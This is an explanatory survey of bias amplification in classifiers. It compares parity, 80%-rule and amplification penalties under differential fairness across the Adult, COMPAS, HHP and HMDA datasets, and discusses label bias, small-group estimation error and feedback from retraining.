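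In lending, more flexible models may widen gaps even if they use nothing that resembles a protected characteristic. In research on American mortgages summarised in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), Fuster and colleagues replaced a traditional model with a machine-learning one. Differences in credit outcomes grew between and within racial and ethnic groups, mainly because the new model could find relationships that the simpler one missed.

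The same summary describes a study by Bartlett and colleagues in which algorithmic lenders had smaller gaps in interest rates than traditional lenders, though Black and Latino borrowers still paid more. Neither comparison uses the disparity in repayment records as its baseline, so neither directly tests amplification. They suggest that replacing human lenders with algorithms can reduce a disparity, while replacing a simple model with a flexible one increases it.

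### Whether balanced data solve the problem

An obvious remedy for models that exaggerate imbalances is to balance the data before training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried this with photographs in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, discarding images until each object or activity appeared equally often with men and with women. They then trained models that did not predict gender.

The researchers measured bias by how well a second program could guess a person's gender from the first model's output. The second program also guessed gender from the correct labels, with enough random errors added to match the first model's accuracy. Amplification is the difference between the two success rates.

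| | Original images | Balanced images |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (COCO) | 9.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Activities (imSitu) | 20.5 points | 21.6 points |

Balancing the data did not reduce the amplification. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because photographs contain unlabelled cues. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may learn to associate children with cooking. If women appear with children more often than men do, the model will then predict cooking too often for women, even when the data contain equal numbers of male and female cooks.

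The size of the effect is less certain. The second program guessed gender from detailed scores for the model but from plain yes/no labels for the dataset, and detailed scores can carry more information about gender. Balancing also cut the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156, and recognition became much worse. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, which penalises a model when a second network can recover gender from its internal representation. This reduced amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

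*DPA* tested the explanation by adding a hidden cue to images. The experiment used equal numbers of images of men and women with and without a sink, and altered one pixel in some of them, more often in images of men with sinks and women without sinks. At the strongest setting, the model was right on 54.5% of test images without the altered pixel and 75.0% of those with it, so it had learned the cue. Its predictions then associated men with sinks, although the labels contained no such association.

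The same researchers also balanced the COMPAS records, keeping 874 people for each combination of race and outcome. Half of each racial group now had a new arrest, so ε_data was 0. But the decision tree predicted a new arrest for 45.8% of Black defendants and 34.5% of white ones, a gap of 11.3 points, compared with 6.7 points on the original records. Balancing the outcomes had not balanced the features the tree used to make its predictions, such as earlier offences. Both penalties, which are identical on balanced data, would apply to this gap.

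Balancing group sizes cannot correct faulty labels. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) describes a model trained to outline tumours in medical images. Its training data had equal numbers of patients from each age group, but less accurate labels for younger patients. The model amplified the bias in those labels. Its disparate impact ratio, which is 1 when groups fare equally, fell to 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

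The faulty labels also distorted the measurement. When the researchers judged a model against them, the performance gap between age groups was 0.056, compared with 0.040 against more reliable labels. A developer who measures amplification against faulty labels may therefore misjudge both how unequal the data are and how much inequality the model has added.

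## What happened when the targets were compared in experiments

Foulds and colleagues trained the same neural network with each of the three targets, on two datasets in a 2019 revision of their paper and on four in *Differential Fairness* (2023). In both papers, the parity penalty lowered ε substantially. The amplification penalty had almost no effect on one dataset in 2019, and in 2023 it pushed ε well past the point where the penalty should have stopped. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison.

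### The 2019 experiment

The 2019 paper used the Adult census records, where the task is to predict an income above $50,000, and the COMPAS records of new arrests. Groups were combinations of race and gender in both datasets, and in Adult they also depended on whether the person was from the United States.

The network had three hidden layers of 16 units each and produced a probability for each person. Foulds and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for all three targets. For comparison, they also trained a classifier without a penalty. They measured ε with both soft and hard counts.

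| Dataset and target | Accuracy | ε, soft | Amplification, soft | ε, hard | Amplification, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no penalty | 83.9% | 1.646 | +0.266 | 2.115 | +0.210 |
| Adult, parity | 81.1% | 0.428 | −0.952 | 1.602 | −0.303 |
| Adult, 80% rule | 82.3% | 0.379 | −1.001 | 1.676 | −0.229 |
| Adult, amplification | 83.9% | 1.629 | +0.249 | 2.034 | +0.129 |
| COMPAS, no penalty | 70.0% | 0.773 | +0.233 | 0.897 | +0.351 |
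| COMPAS, parity | 68.6% | 0.180 | −0.360 | 0.207 | −0.339 |
| COMPAS, 80% rule | 68.4% | 0.281 | −0.259 | 0.671 | +0.125 |
| COMPAS, amplification | 69.2% | 0.410 | −0.130 | 0.884 | +0.338 |

On Adult, the amplification penalty did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered ε only from 1.646 to 1.629, so the classifier still amplified the disparity. The parity penalty lowered ε to 0.428 with the same λ, so a weak λ cannot explain the small change. If the threshold had been the test data's ε_data, the amplification penalty should have lowered ε in the same way until it reached that level.

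The likelier reason is that the threshold in training was higher. Subtracting the amplification from ε gives the baseline for each row, which for Adult is 1.380 with soft counts and 1.905 with hard counts. These should agree because the labels are the same, though different amounts of smoothing could explain the gap. The paper also reports an ε of 1.975 for the Adult dataset, measured with all three characteristics. If the training threshold was near 1.905 or 1.975, the ordinary classifier was already below it and the penalty was zero.

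On COMPAS the amplification penalty cut soft ε by almost half, to below the baseline of 0.540, but hardly changed the decisions. Hard ε fell only from 0.897 to 0.884, which left the largest ratio between groups about 1.4 times as large as in the labels. Soft ε therefore made the penalty look more effective than it was, which is the weakness of soft counts shown in the worked example.

The parity penalty did better on COMPAS, where hard ε fell to 0.207. On Adult it cut soft ε by 74% but hard ε by only 24%, so one outcome was still about five times as likely in one group as in another.

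Small differences in the table mean little, since neither paper's tables include margins of error. On Adult, for instance, the parity target ended with a higher soft ε (0.428) than the looser 80% target (0.379).

### Four datasets and two ways of training

*Differential Fairness* added two larger datasets. HHP comes from a competition to predict hospital stays, and HMDA from the records that American mortgage lenders must keep by law.

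| Dataset | People | What the network predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7,220 | New arrest within two years | 8 (race, gender) |
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | 16 (race, gender, nationality) |
| HHP | 171,070 | Charlson Index, an estimate of mortality risk, above zero | 18 (age, gender) |
| HMDA | 2.33 million | Approval of a mortgage application | 12 (race, ethnicity, gender) |

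The researchers made these counts after merging racial categories with very few people into "other". Merging makes ε easier to estimate but hides any differences within the merged group.

The network had the same shape as before, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.001 instead of 0.01. The researchers also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

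They trained each model in two ways, using either all the training data at each step (full batch) or a small random sample (minibatch). HMDA was too large for full-batch training, so its full-batch models used a random tenth of the training data.

### Estimating ε from small batches

The running totals that *Differential Fairness* keeps for each group are its number of members and its number of expected positive predictions. At each step the algorithm scales the batch's counts up to the size of the full dataset and mixes them into the totals:

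new total = (1 − ρ) × old total + ρ × (people in the dataset / people in the batch) × count in the batch

ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each batch gets. Suppose the training data has 20,000 people, 40 of them in the rare group, and each batch has 200 people. About two thirds of batches will contain nobody from the group. Let the running totals be 40 members and 12 expected positives, a rate of 30%, and let ρ be 0.1.

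If the next batch has one member of the group, with a predicted probability of 50%, the scaled counts are 100 members and 50 positives. The totals become 46 and 15.8, a rate of 34%, whereas the batch alone would have given 50%. If the next batch has no members of the group, the totals shrink to 36 and 10.8, and the rate stays at 30%. The algorithm then smooths the totals and calculates ε from them.

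This makes the estimate steadier, but it has two drawbacks. The totals include predictions from earlier versions of the model, so they lag behind the current one. Each step can also adjust the model only through people in the current batch. If the batch has no one from the group with the lowest rate, that step acts only on the group with the highest rate.

The paper proves that the estimate converges if ρ shrinks towards zero over time. The researchers kept ρ fixed in their experiments and found that this worked well enough.

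### How the researchers chose λ

In 2023 the researchers tuned λ separately for each target, dataset and training method. They chose the value that gave the lowest ε on held-out development data, provided that accuracy there fell by no more than 5% from the ordinary classifier's. They note that other developers could choose a different limit.

This rule suits the parity penalty, which is meant to make ε as low as possible, but it suits the amplification penalty badly. A model whose ε equals ε_data satisfies the amplification penalty, but the rule will reject it in favour of any model with a lower ε that stays within the accuracy allowance.

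### The 2023 results

The table gives ε on test data, measured with soft counts. The ε_data column again comes from subtracting the reported amplification from ε.

| Dataset and training | ε_data | No penalty | Parity | 80% rule | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, full batch | 0.538 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.252 | 0.308 |
| COMPAS, minibatch | 0.538 | 0.888 | 0.176 | 0.343 | 0.374 |
| Adult, full batch | 1.380 | 1.591 | 0.305 | 0.442 | 1.194 |
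| Adult, minibatch | 1.380 | 1.446 | 0.104 | 0.259 | 0.648 |
| HHP, full batch | 1.460 | 1.654 | 0.215 | 0.277 | 1.232 |
| HHP, minibatch | 1.460 | 1.791 | 0.210 | 0.229 | 0.762 |
| HMDA, full batch | 0.661 | 0.553 | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.605 |
| HMDA, minibatch | 0.661 | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0.296 | 0.417 |

Accuracy on the same test data was as follows.

| Dataset and training | No penalty | Parity | 80% rule | Amplification |
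|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, full batch | 67.1% | 67.2% | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| COMPAS, minibatch | 68.3% | 67.1% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| Adult, full batch | 83.1% | 79.5% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Adult, minibatch | 83.2% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| HHP, full batch | 84.8% | 80.1% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| HHP, minibatch | 84.3% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 83.2% |
| HMDA, full batch | 84.9% | 80.0% | 80.3% | 85.6% |
| HMDA, minibatch | 86.3% | 81.9% | 82.1% | 84.8% |

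The parity penalty reduced ε to between 0.104 and 0.305 in every setting, which met or came close to the 80% threshold. Outside COMPAS, it lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 4.9 points. On COMPAS with full-batch training, accuracy rose very slightly, perhaps because the penalty stopped the network from fitting quirks of a small dataset.

The ordinary classifier amplified the disparity in seven of the eight settings, with ε exceeding ε_data by between 0.012 and 0.350. In the same seven, the amplification penalty lowered ε by more than this excess, by between 0.256 and 1.029. With minibatch training on Adult, for example, the excess was 0.066 and ε fell by 0.798. The penalised classifier ended below ε_data in all eight settings, although the penalty is zero below that level and so does not push ε any lower.

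The exception was HMDA with full-batch training. The ordinary classifier's ε was 0.553, already below the baseline of 0.661, so the penalty should have been zero. The model trained with the penalty had a slightly higher ε, 0.605, and slightly higher accuracy. If the penalty was zero throughout training, the two models had the same objective and differed only in their random starting points, their dropout and 50 extra training steps. The variation between runs would then be about 0.05 in ε and 0.7 points in accuracy, even on the largest dataset.

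As expected, the amplification penalty reduced accuracy less than the parity penalty in five of the eight settings, by 0.7 points in both Adult settings and by 2.9 to 5.6 points in the other three. It reduced accuracy slightly more in the remaining three settings, by at most 0.7 points. Two of those were on COMPAS, whose test set has about 1,440 people, so the standard error of an accuracy of 67% is about 1.2 points. The third was HHP with full-batch training, where the two penalties gave almost the same accuracy. The amplification penalty did very little to reduce the disparity in that setting, with an ε of 1.232 compared with 0.215 for parity.

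Accuracy also hides a change in how many people receive a positive prediction. About 24% of the people in Adult have a high income, so a classifier that always predicts a low income is right about 76% of the time. *Differential Fairness* reports the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive labels that the classifier finds. With full-batch training on Adult, F1 fell from 0.60 without a penalty to 0.38 with the parity penalty and 0.42 with the amplification penalty.

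Together with the accuracy and the 24%, these scores imply that the ordinary classifier predicted a high income for about 18% of people, the parity classifier for about 9% and the amplification classifier for about 10%. Both penalties therefore removed far more positive predictions than they added. Critics of parity warn about this levelling down, and it also happened with the milder amplification target.

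The 2023 paper measured ε only with soft counts, not from the classifiers' final decisions, so its figures may understate how unequal those decisions were. In the 2019 results on COMPAS, a classifier with a soft ε of 0.410 had a hard ε of 0.884.

### Penalties based on other measures

Both papers also replaced ε with the subgroup fairness measure of Kearns and colleagues, which gives small groups less weight, and again tried a target of zero and a target equal to the data's own level. Penalising ε usually improved the subgroup score too, but penalising the subgroup score improved ε much less. In the 2019 results on the Adult dataset, for example, a target of zero for the subgroup score gave a soft ε of 1.334, while a target of zero for ε gave 0.428.

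In 2023 the researchers also calculated each group's own unfairness under both measures. The penalties on ε reduced this unfairness for groups of all sizes, while the subgroup penalties made very small groups worse off under both measures. The choice of which measure to penalise therefore affected small groups at either target.

### Why ε fell below the target

The overshoot is partly due to the rule for choosing λ, which favours a low ε. The rule also led to very large values of λ.

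| Dataset and training | λ, parity | λ, amplification | How far ε ended below ε_data (amplification penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, full batch | 0.8 | 50 | 0.230 |
| COMPAS, minibatch | 1 | 70 | 0.164 |
| Adult, full batch | 0.1 | 10 | 0.186 |
| Adult, minibatch | 1 | 25 | 0.732 |
| HHP, full batch | 0.1 | 50 | 0.228 |
| HHP, minibatch | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.698 |
| HMDA, full batch | 0.07 | 1 | 0.056 |
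| HMDA, minibatch | 0.6 | 1 | 0.244 |

A large λ can push ε well below the threshold because the optimiser moves in finite steps, although in theory a larger λ can only hold ε more firmly at the threshold. Both experiments used the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Suppose that λ is 50, that the penalty is active in one step in ten, and that its unweighted gradient is as large as that of the ordinary loss. Adam would then shrink the steps that follow only the ordinary loss to about a sixteenth of their normal size. ε could fall far below the threshold in a few steps and need many more to return, and the model would lose accuracy in the meantime.

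However, the size of λ does not fully explain the overshoot. Minibatch training on Adult with a λ of 25 overshot slightly more than HHP did with a λ of 1,000. On COMPAS in 2019, ε ended 0.130 below the baseline with a λ of only 0.1.

The overshoot could also have occurred because ε_data was lower in the training data, which sets the threshold, than in the test data, which sets the baseline for comparison. But *Differential Fairness* lists values of 1.316 for COMPAS, 1.975 for Adult, 2.251 for HHP and 0.850 for HMDA for the datasets with all their characteristics. These are all above the test baselines, and above the ε of the ordinary classifier in all eight settings. With thresholds that high, the ordinary classifiers would have incurred no penalty by the end of training. Either the training thresholds were lower, or the penalty took effect during temporary spikes in ε.

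Dropout could cause such spikes, although on average it should leave ε above the target, not below it. Suppose the network's scores give one group a probability of 27% and another 4.7%, so that ε is 1.74. If dropout shifts each score up or down by 1.5 at random, the average probabilities become 35% and 9.7%, and ε is 1.28. The penalty would then be based on a smaller disparity than the finished classifier has, because dropout is off once training ends.

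But the random shifts also make ε jump from step to step, especially when the smallest group has only a few members. A jump above the threshold switches the penalty on, and with a λ of 10 or more the penalty then dominates the step. This would fit the 2023 result on Adult with full-batch training, where the network lost 2.9 points of accuracy even though its ordinary excess was only 0.211. Recording the penalty at each step and training all three targets with the same λ would show whether this happened.

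### How much the threshold depends on chance

The parity and 80% thresholds are fixed numbers, but the amplification threshold is estimated from the data, and the smallest groups can determine it. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) report that when the Adult dataset is divided by gender and nationality, the smallest group has 963 people. When race is added, the median group has 172 people and the smallest has 5.

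When p is a group's true rate and n its size, the logarithm of its estimated rate has a standard error of about

√( (1 − p) / (n × p) )

For a group of 172 with a true rate of 10%, the standard error of the log rate is 0.23, about the same as the 80% threshold of 0.2231. Because ε depends on the highest and lowest of many such rates, the errors do not cancel. If all 16 groups in Adult had 172 members and the same true rate of 10%, the true ε would be 0, but chance alone would typically produce a measured ε of about 0.8.

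Smoothing can instead make the estimate of ε too low. Suppose a group of five people has a true rate of 10% and the highest group's rate is 40%, so the true ε is ln 4, or 1.386. There is a 59% chance that nobody in the small group has a positive label. Adding 1 to the positive and negative counts then gives a rate of 1/7 and an estimated ε of 1.03. If one person has a positive label (a 33% chance), the rate is 2/7 and the estimate is 0.34, so one person's label changes the threshold by 0.69.

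The classifier's soft ε varies less by chance than ε_data does. Five predicted probabilities near 10% average about 10%, whatever the five labels are. If the labels are extreme by chance, they can therefore raise ε_data without raising the classifier's ε, which makes the amplification penalty more likely to be inactive. This may have happened on the Adult dataset in 2019.

Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, tested estimates of ε on artificial data for which the true value was known. One group made up 5% of the population and had a positive rate of 5%, while the largest group had a rate of 95%, so the true ε was ln 19, or 2.94. They compared smoothed counts, a bootstrap that averaged the results from 1,000 samples of people drawn from the data with repeats allowed, and a Bayesian method that drew each group's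 rate from a range of values consistent with its counts.

The smoothed, bootstrap and Bayesian estimates all approached the true value of 2.94 as the data grew. The Bayesian estimate had the smallest error at every sample size, and the bootstrap did slightly worse than plain smoothing on small samples. The bootstrap estimates formed two clusters, one near the true value and one whose position depended on the smoothing constant. The second cluster comes from samples in which nobody in the rare group has a positive label, which happens about 8% of the time when the group has 50 people. With the constant of 0.01 that Morina and colleagues used, ε is then about 8.5.

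Their audit of Adult applied the ε formula to false-positive rates and found a value of 1.77 for combinations of age and gender. Adding race raised it to 8.14, which would mean that one group's false-positive rate was about 3,400 times another's. A ratio that large probably comes from a group with almost no false positives, where the smoothing constant largely determines the result.

### Whether amplification is distinguishable from noise

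Both ε values used to calculate amplification are estimates, and both have some error. The Bayesian study by Foulds and colleagues looked for ways to reduce that error. Their preferred method first predicts each group's rate from its separate characteristics, such as being a woman and being Black, then adjusts that prediction using the group's own records. The estimate for a group of five stays close to the prediction, but with several thousand people it largely follows the group's own data.

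One experiment estimated ε from 1% of the data and compared it with its value on the full data. For a logistic regression trained on Adult, the average error was 2.105 with raw counts, 0.740 with smoothed counts and 0.341 with the preferred method. For the COMPAS system's own scores, the errors were 0.541, 0.485 and 0.393 respectively. On COMPAS, a simpler Bayesian logistic regression had the lowest error, 0.208.

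With little data, the methods gave conflicting results on whether the classifier had increased or reduced the disparity, but with all of the data, every method showed an increase on both datasets. The best estimate for the COMPAS system was an amplification of about 0.5, with an even chance that the true figure was between 0.35 and 0.65. That range is 0.30 wide, nearly as large as the largest excess (0.350) that the amplification penalty had to remove in the 2023 experiments.

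Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS's scores. One possible reason is that their measure is an average, so one small group hardly affects it, even when that group produces a large ε. Foulds and colleagues report a similar case in the supplement to the Bayesian paper. They found that the logistic regression on Adult almost certainly amplified ε, but that its amplification of the subgroup fairness score was about as likely to be negative as positive.

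### Related tests by other researchers

Two other studies are relevant to the comparison, although neither trained a classifier with ε_data as its target. In one, Morina and colleagues adjusted a trained model's decisions by setting a separate cut-off for each group. On Adult, with groups based on age and gender, they limited ε for both true-positive and false-positive rates to 0.384. The adjusted decisions met the limit, and the error rate rose only from 14.1% to 14.6%. These figures come from the data they used to choose the cut-offs, so results for new people could be worse. But because their method adjusts the decisions directly, it avoids the gap between soft and hard counts that made the amplification penalty fail on COMPAS.

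After adding race, they limited ε to 2.15 and tried randomly changing some of the model's yes/no predictions without setting new cut-offs. The best solution made every positive prediction for Asian and Pacific Islander women over 50 negative, because the model was wrong about this group more often than right. A fairness limit can therefore lead to a rule that excludes an entire group when that group is very small.

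Kanubala and Valera trained a logistic regression on each of their five artificial loan datasets, using 7,500 applicants for training and 2,500 for testing. They report that the classifier amplified the disparity in the datasets where gender and race each affected approval separately, whether or not their combination had an added effect. Some measures showed a disparity in the classifier's predictions even for the dataset with no planted bias. But Kanubala and Valera rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the datasets, so a higher score for the classifier than for the labels does not prove that the underlying gap grew.

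## Whether the disparity in the data is an acceptable baseline

People who agree on how the two penalties work can still disagree about which one to use. The amplification penalty is reasonable if the labels record a real difference between groups, but if the labels are biased, it lets the classifier keep the bias.

### The label and what it stands for

Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, express this disagreement as a set of theorems. They use a framework by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, in which the "construct" is the quantity that a decision should depend on. For a court that uses COMPAS, the construct is whether a defendant reoffends, and the label is a new arrest. For a university, the construct is whether a student will succeed, and the label may be whether the student graduated within six years.

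Usually nobody can observe the construct, so anyone judging a classifier has to assume something about how it relates to the label. Friedler and colleagues describe two opposite assumptions, the first of which underlies Foulds and colleagues' case for parity:

- **We're All Equal:** the construct does not vary with group, so any gap in the labels comes from the way the data arose.
- **What You See Is What You Get:** each person's label equals their construct, so any gap in the labels is real.

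Someone might accept the second assumption for loan repayments and the first for arrests.

Yeom and Tschantz define disparity amplification as a gap in a classifier's predictions that is wider than the gap in the construct. For yes/no outcomes, they measure both gaps in percentage points. They allow a gap as wide as the construct's because a classifier that predicted the construct perfectly would have that gap. Their definition has the same form as bias amplification, but its baseline is the gap in the construct instead of the label. Since the construct is hidden, they don't expect anyone to measure it directly. They use the definition to work out which fairness criteria make sense under which assumptions.

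### Which assumption supports which criterion

In their framework, an assumption supports a criterion if every classifier that meets the criterion is free of disparity amplification, and if the criterion allows a classifier that predicts the construct perfectly.

The We're All Equal worldview supports demographic parity. A classifier that selects both groups at equal rates cannot amplify a gap in the data. If the groups do not differ in the construct, a perfect classifier also selects them at equal rates. If they do differ, parity limits accuracy, averaged over the two groups, to at most 1 minus half the gap in the construct, even with perfect information. With true rates of 65% and 35%, the limit is 85%.

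The What You See Is What You Get worldview supports equalised odds. If a classifier's error rates are equal across groups, the gap in its predictions can be smaller than the gap in the labels but never larger. A classifier that reproduces every label also satisfies equalised odds. But if the labels are wrong, a classifier can satisfy equalised odds and still amplify the true disparity.

Predictive parity requires that people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. It does not support the aim of limiting amplification under either assumption. The ordinary classifier in the worked example satisfies it, because in both groups 80% of the people it accepts and 20% of those it rejects have positive labels. Yet the gap between the groups is 50 points in its predictions, compared with 30 in the labels. Yeom and Tschantz show that predictive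 parity never allows a gap narrower than the one in the labels, and sets almost no upper limit. With the same base rates, a classifier could accept 99% of group A and 1% of group B and still satisfy predictive parity, if 65.3% of the accepted people and 34.7% of the rejected people in each group had positive labels.

Calibration limits the gap in average scores, but a cut-off can undo this, as in the worked example. Yeom and Tschantz show that the resulting gap can be almost total even when the groups have equal base rates.

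### When arrests stand in for offences

Suppose a court has records of two groups of 1,000 defendants each, and 400 people in each group commit another offence. Police arrest 200 of the 400 in group A, 300 of the 400 in group B, and nobody else. The offence rates are equal, but the arrest rates are 20% and 30%, so ε_data is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

A classifier that correctly predicts every arrest labels 20% of group A and 30% of group B as high risk. With arrests as the labels, it is 100% accurate, satisfies equalised odds and has an amplification of 0. The offences themselves have an ε of 0, so relative to them the classifier has added a disparity of 0.405. It identifies 75% of the people who reoffend in group B but 50% of those in group A.

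The effect on innocent people appears when the classifier has less information. Suppose the only useful feature is a person's neighbourhood, which reveals their group. An accurate model then gives everyone in group A a 20% risk and everyone in group B a 30% risk. Its soft ε is again 0.405, so the amplification penalty is 0. Someone in group B who will not reoffend has a risk score 50% higher than a similar person in group A. The parity penalty would push the two scores together, which is the right correction in this case.

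The size of the distortion is unknown. In the COMPAS records used in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), the reoffending rate is 52.3% for African-American defendants and 39.1% for white ones. If both groups reoffended equally often, police would need to arrest African-American reoffenders 1.34 times as often as white ones to produce the whole gap. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that Black Americans are arrested more often than white Americans for the same crime, so enforcement probably explains some of the gap, but this evidence doesn't show that it explains all of it.

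### Between the two assumptions

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, so they introduce a number, α, for the share of the label gap that the construct explains. Under We're All Equal, α is 0. If the labels are accurate, it is 1. The matching test requires

gap in predictions ≤ α × gap in labels

Setting α = 0 gives demographic parity, and setting α = 1 gives the amplification target, measured in percentage points instead of ratios. Choosing between the two penalties therefore means choosing between α = 0 and α = 1.

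In the worked example, the labels have a 30-point gap. If half of that gap is real, the classifier is allowed a 15-point gap. With selection rates of 57.5% and 42.5%, that corresponds to a target threshold ε1 of 0.30, about halfway between the parity target and ε_data.

The theorems also show that setting α too low reduces accuracy and setting it too high permits discrimination. If the true value is 0.5, a developer who enforces parity can get at most 92.5% accuracy on the construct. A developer who uses the amplification target can get a classifier with a 30-point gap where only 15 points are justified.

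α depends on the construct, so it can't be calculated from the training data. Yeom and Tschantz suggest setting it through "social research and public dialogue". Their scale for α also stops at 1, so it excludes cases where the labels understate a real difference.

Even if the baseline is correct, the gap in decisions may match it for a different reason. Suppose the base rates of 65% and 35% are accurate, and a lender accepts 65% of group A and 35% of group B by lottery. The amplification is 0, although the lender's decisions depend only on group and not on whether an applicant would repay. Under Yeom and Tschantz's stricter definition, the permitted gap is the gap in the construct, here repayment, multiplied by how strongly decisions respond to it. The lottery accepts 54.5% of people who would repay and 45.5% of those who would not, a difference of 9 points, so the permitted gap is 9% of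 30 points, or 2.7 points.

### A diagnosis or a training target

Yeom and Tschantz regard disparity amplification as a symptom and do not recommend training a classifier to avoid it. The cause might be a faulty learning algorithm, labels that do not match the construct, or features that carry too little information, and each needs a different remedy. Training a classifier to avoid amplification can also make it discriminate in another way. In one of their examples, an extreme form of Hardt's objection to demographic parity, half of each group is qualified, and the classifier accepts the qualified people from one group and the unqualified people from the other.

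One reply is that such a classifier would have a very high ordinary loss. A developer may also have no better labels or features and still have to decide whom to accept.

The strength of this reply depends on the cause of the disparity. In the worked example, the labels are sound and the excess comes from the cut-off, so limiting the gap in decisions corrects the fault. In the arrest records, the labels are at fault. The amplification penalty can neither correct nor detect this, because its threshold comes from the same labels. A developer who takes a zero penalty as proof that nothing is wrong would be making the mistake that Yeom and Tschantz warn about.

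### Training on biased labels

Ceccon and colleagues tested how much biased labels matter by adding the bias themselves. They used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets, and changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data. In other runs they removed members of that group, or changed how easily a model could infer group membership from the other features. They left the test data unaltered so they could evaluate each model against the original labels.

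Removing people from the data did less harm than researchers usually assume. Biased labels combined with features that reveal group membership did far more harm, because a model could learn a false pattern from the labels and use the features to apply it to the affected group.

Bias of this kind also loosens the amplification penalty. In the German credit records that Ceccon and colleagues used, 72.8% of people over 25 and 57.9% of younger people are good credit risks, so ε_data is 0.439. If someone changed a fifth of the younger people's good labels to bad, ε_data would rise to 0.68 and the penalty would permit a wider gap, while the parity threshold would stay at 0.

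In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated a loan market in which one group started with less wealth and fewer jobs. In most scenarios they also raised the favoured group's loan scores by 40% to 60% and cut the other group's by the same percentage. They compared ways of training a classifier on the resulting approvals. A demographic parity constraint ranked first for fairness in all 16 scenarios when the classifier received all the data at once, and in 15 of 16 when the data arrived in small batches.

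This result favours parity less than it seems, because Inácio and colleagues included the gap in selection rates in their fairness score, and the constraint reduces that gap. An equalised odds constraint ranked first for predictive performance in 14 of the 16 scenarios with all the data at once, but performance was measured against the simulated approvals, which contained the planted bias. They did not test a target based on the disparity in the data.

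In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) detect biased labels without a clean set for comparison. They work with images in which annotators have outlined an object, such as a skin lesion. They train models on part of the data, apply them to the rest, and count the places where a confident prediction disagrees with the annotator's outline. A higher count in one group suggests that its labels are worse, and the direction of the disagreements shows whether annotators drew too much or too little. They caution that the estimates are indirect, since the model may be wrong. The method would probably fail on the arrest records, because a model trained on arrests would learn the bias and agree with the labels.

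### Retraining on a classifier's own decisions

A classifier can also make the labels more biased when its decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A lender, for example, sees repayment only for people who received a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that simple methods which ignore this do not guarantee fairness. Its method predicts the missing labels and adjusts for errors in those predictions. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a system given every true label.

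*Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that sorts complaints to New York's city government. The classifier's decisions about which complaints to escalate become its later training records, so areas with few escalations can get steadily less attention. One proposed remedy is to escalate a random sample of low-priority complaints, so that some records do not depend on the classifier. Rejected people may also stop applying, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns that one group could eventually disappear from the pool of candidates.

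Evidence from language models suggests that ordinary quality measures can miss widening disparities. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes models trained repeatedly on text produced by earlier versions. Gaps between demographic groups widened before general quality fell much. In one setting, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 16.07 to 10.55 by the fifth round while disparities grew. These models produce text and do not make loan decisions, so the result is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

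Small excesses also accumulate under the amplification target if a developer measures ε_data again each time. Suppose each new classifier has an ε that is 0.05 above its baseline, and its decisions become the next training labels. After ten rounds ε has risen by 0.5, and the largest ratio between groups is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times its original size. Starting from the worked example's ε_data of 0.619, the ratios are:

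| Round | No excess | Excess of 0.05 per round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 1.86 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.86 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 3.06 |

An excess of 0.05 is not large compared with the soft excess of 0.249 that the amplification penalty left in the 2019 experiment on Adult. Two rounds at 0.249 would add about as much as ten at 0.05.

A developer can prevent the accumulation by keeping the original ε_data as the baseline for every later classifier, which limits the total increase to 0.05. Training on all past data instead of the latest batch slows the increase but doesn't stop it. If each round adds the same number of records, the ratio after ten rounds is about 1.16 times the original. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites earlier work in which retraining on all past data and retraining on the latest batch produced different patterns of fairness over time.

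Removing all of the amplification still leaves the original disparity. If the groups' true repayment rates converged, a lender that trained on its own past approvals and exactly met the target of no amplification could still keep the old gap indefinitely. The parity target does not carry the old gap forward, because its threshold does not come from the data.

Whether parity helps over time depends on how decisions affect the people who receive them. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study a lender whose loans raise applicants' credit scores if repaid and lower them if not. They compare policies that weight fairness differently, and judge each by its results on the population it creates.

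They find that a fairer policy can also be better for the lender. If fairness means improving the worse-off group's position without accepting fewer people from any group, the result depends on applicants at the lender's break-even point, where a loan costs as much on average as a refusal. When accepting disadvantaged applicants at that point leaves them cheaper for the lender to serve than rejecting them would, every policy that gives fairness less than a certain weight is worse for the lender than some fairer one. If fairness instead means narrowing the gap, which can reduce the advantaged group's acceptance rate, the lender's gain from the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss from the advantaged group.

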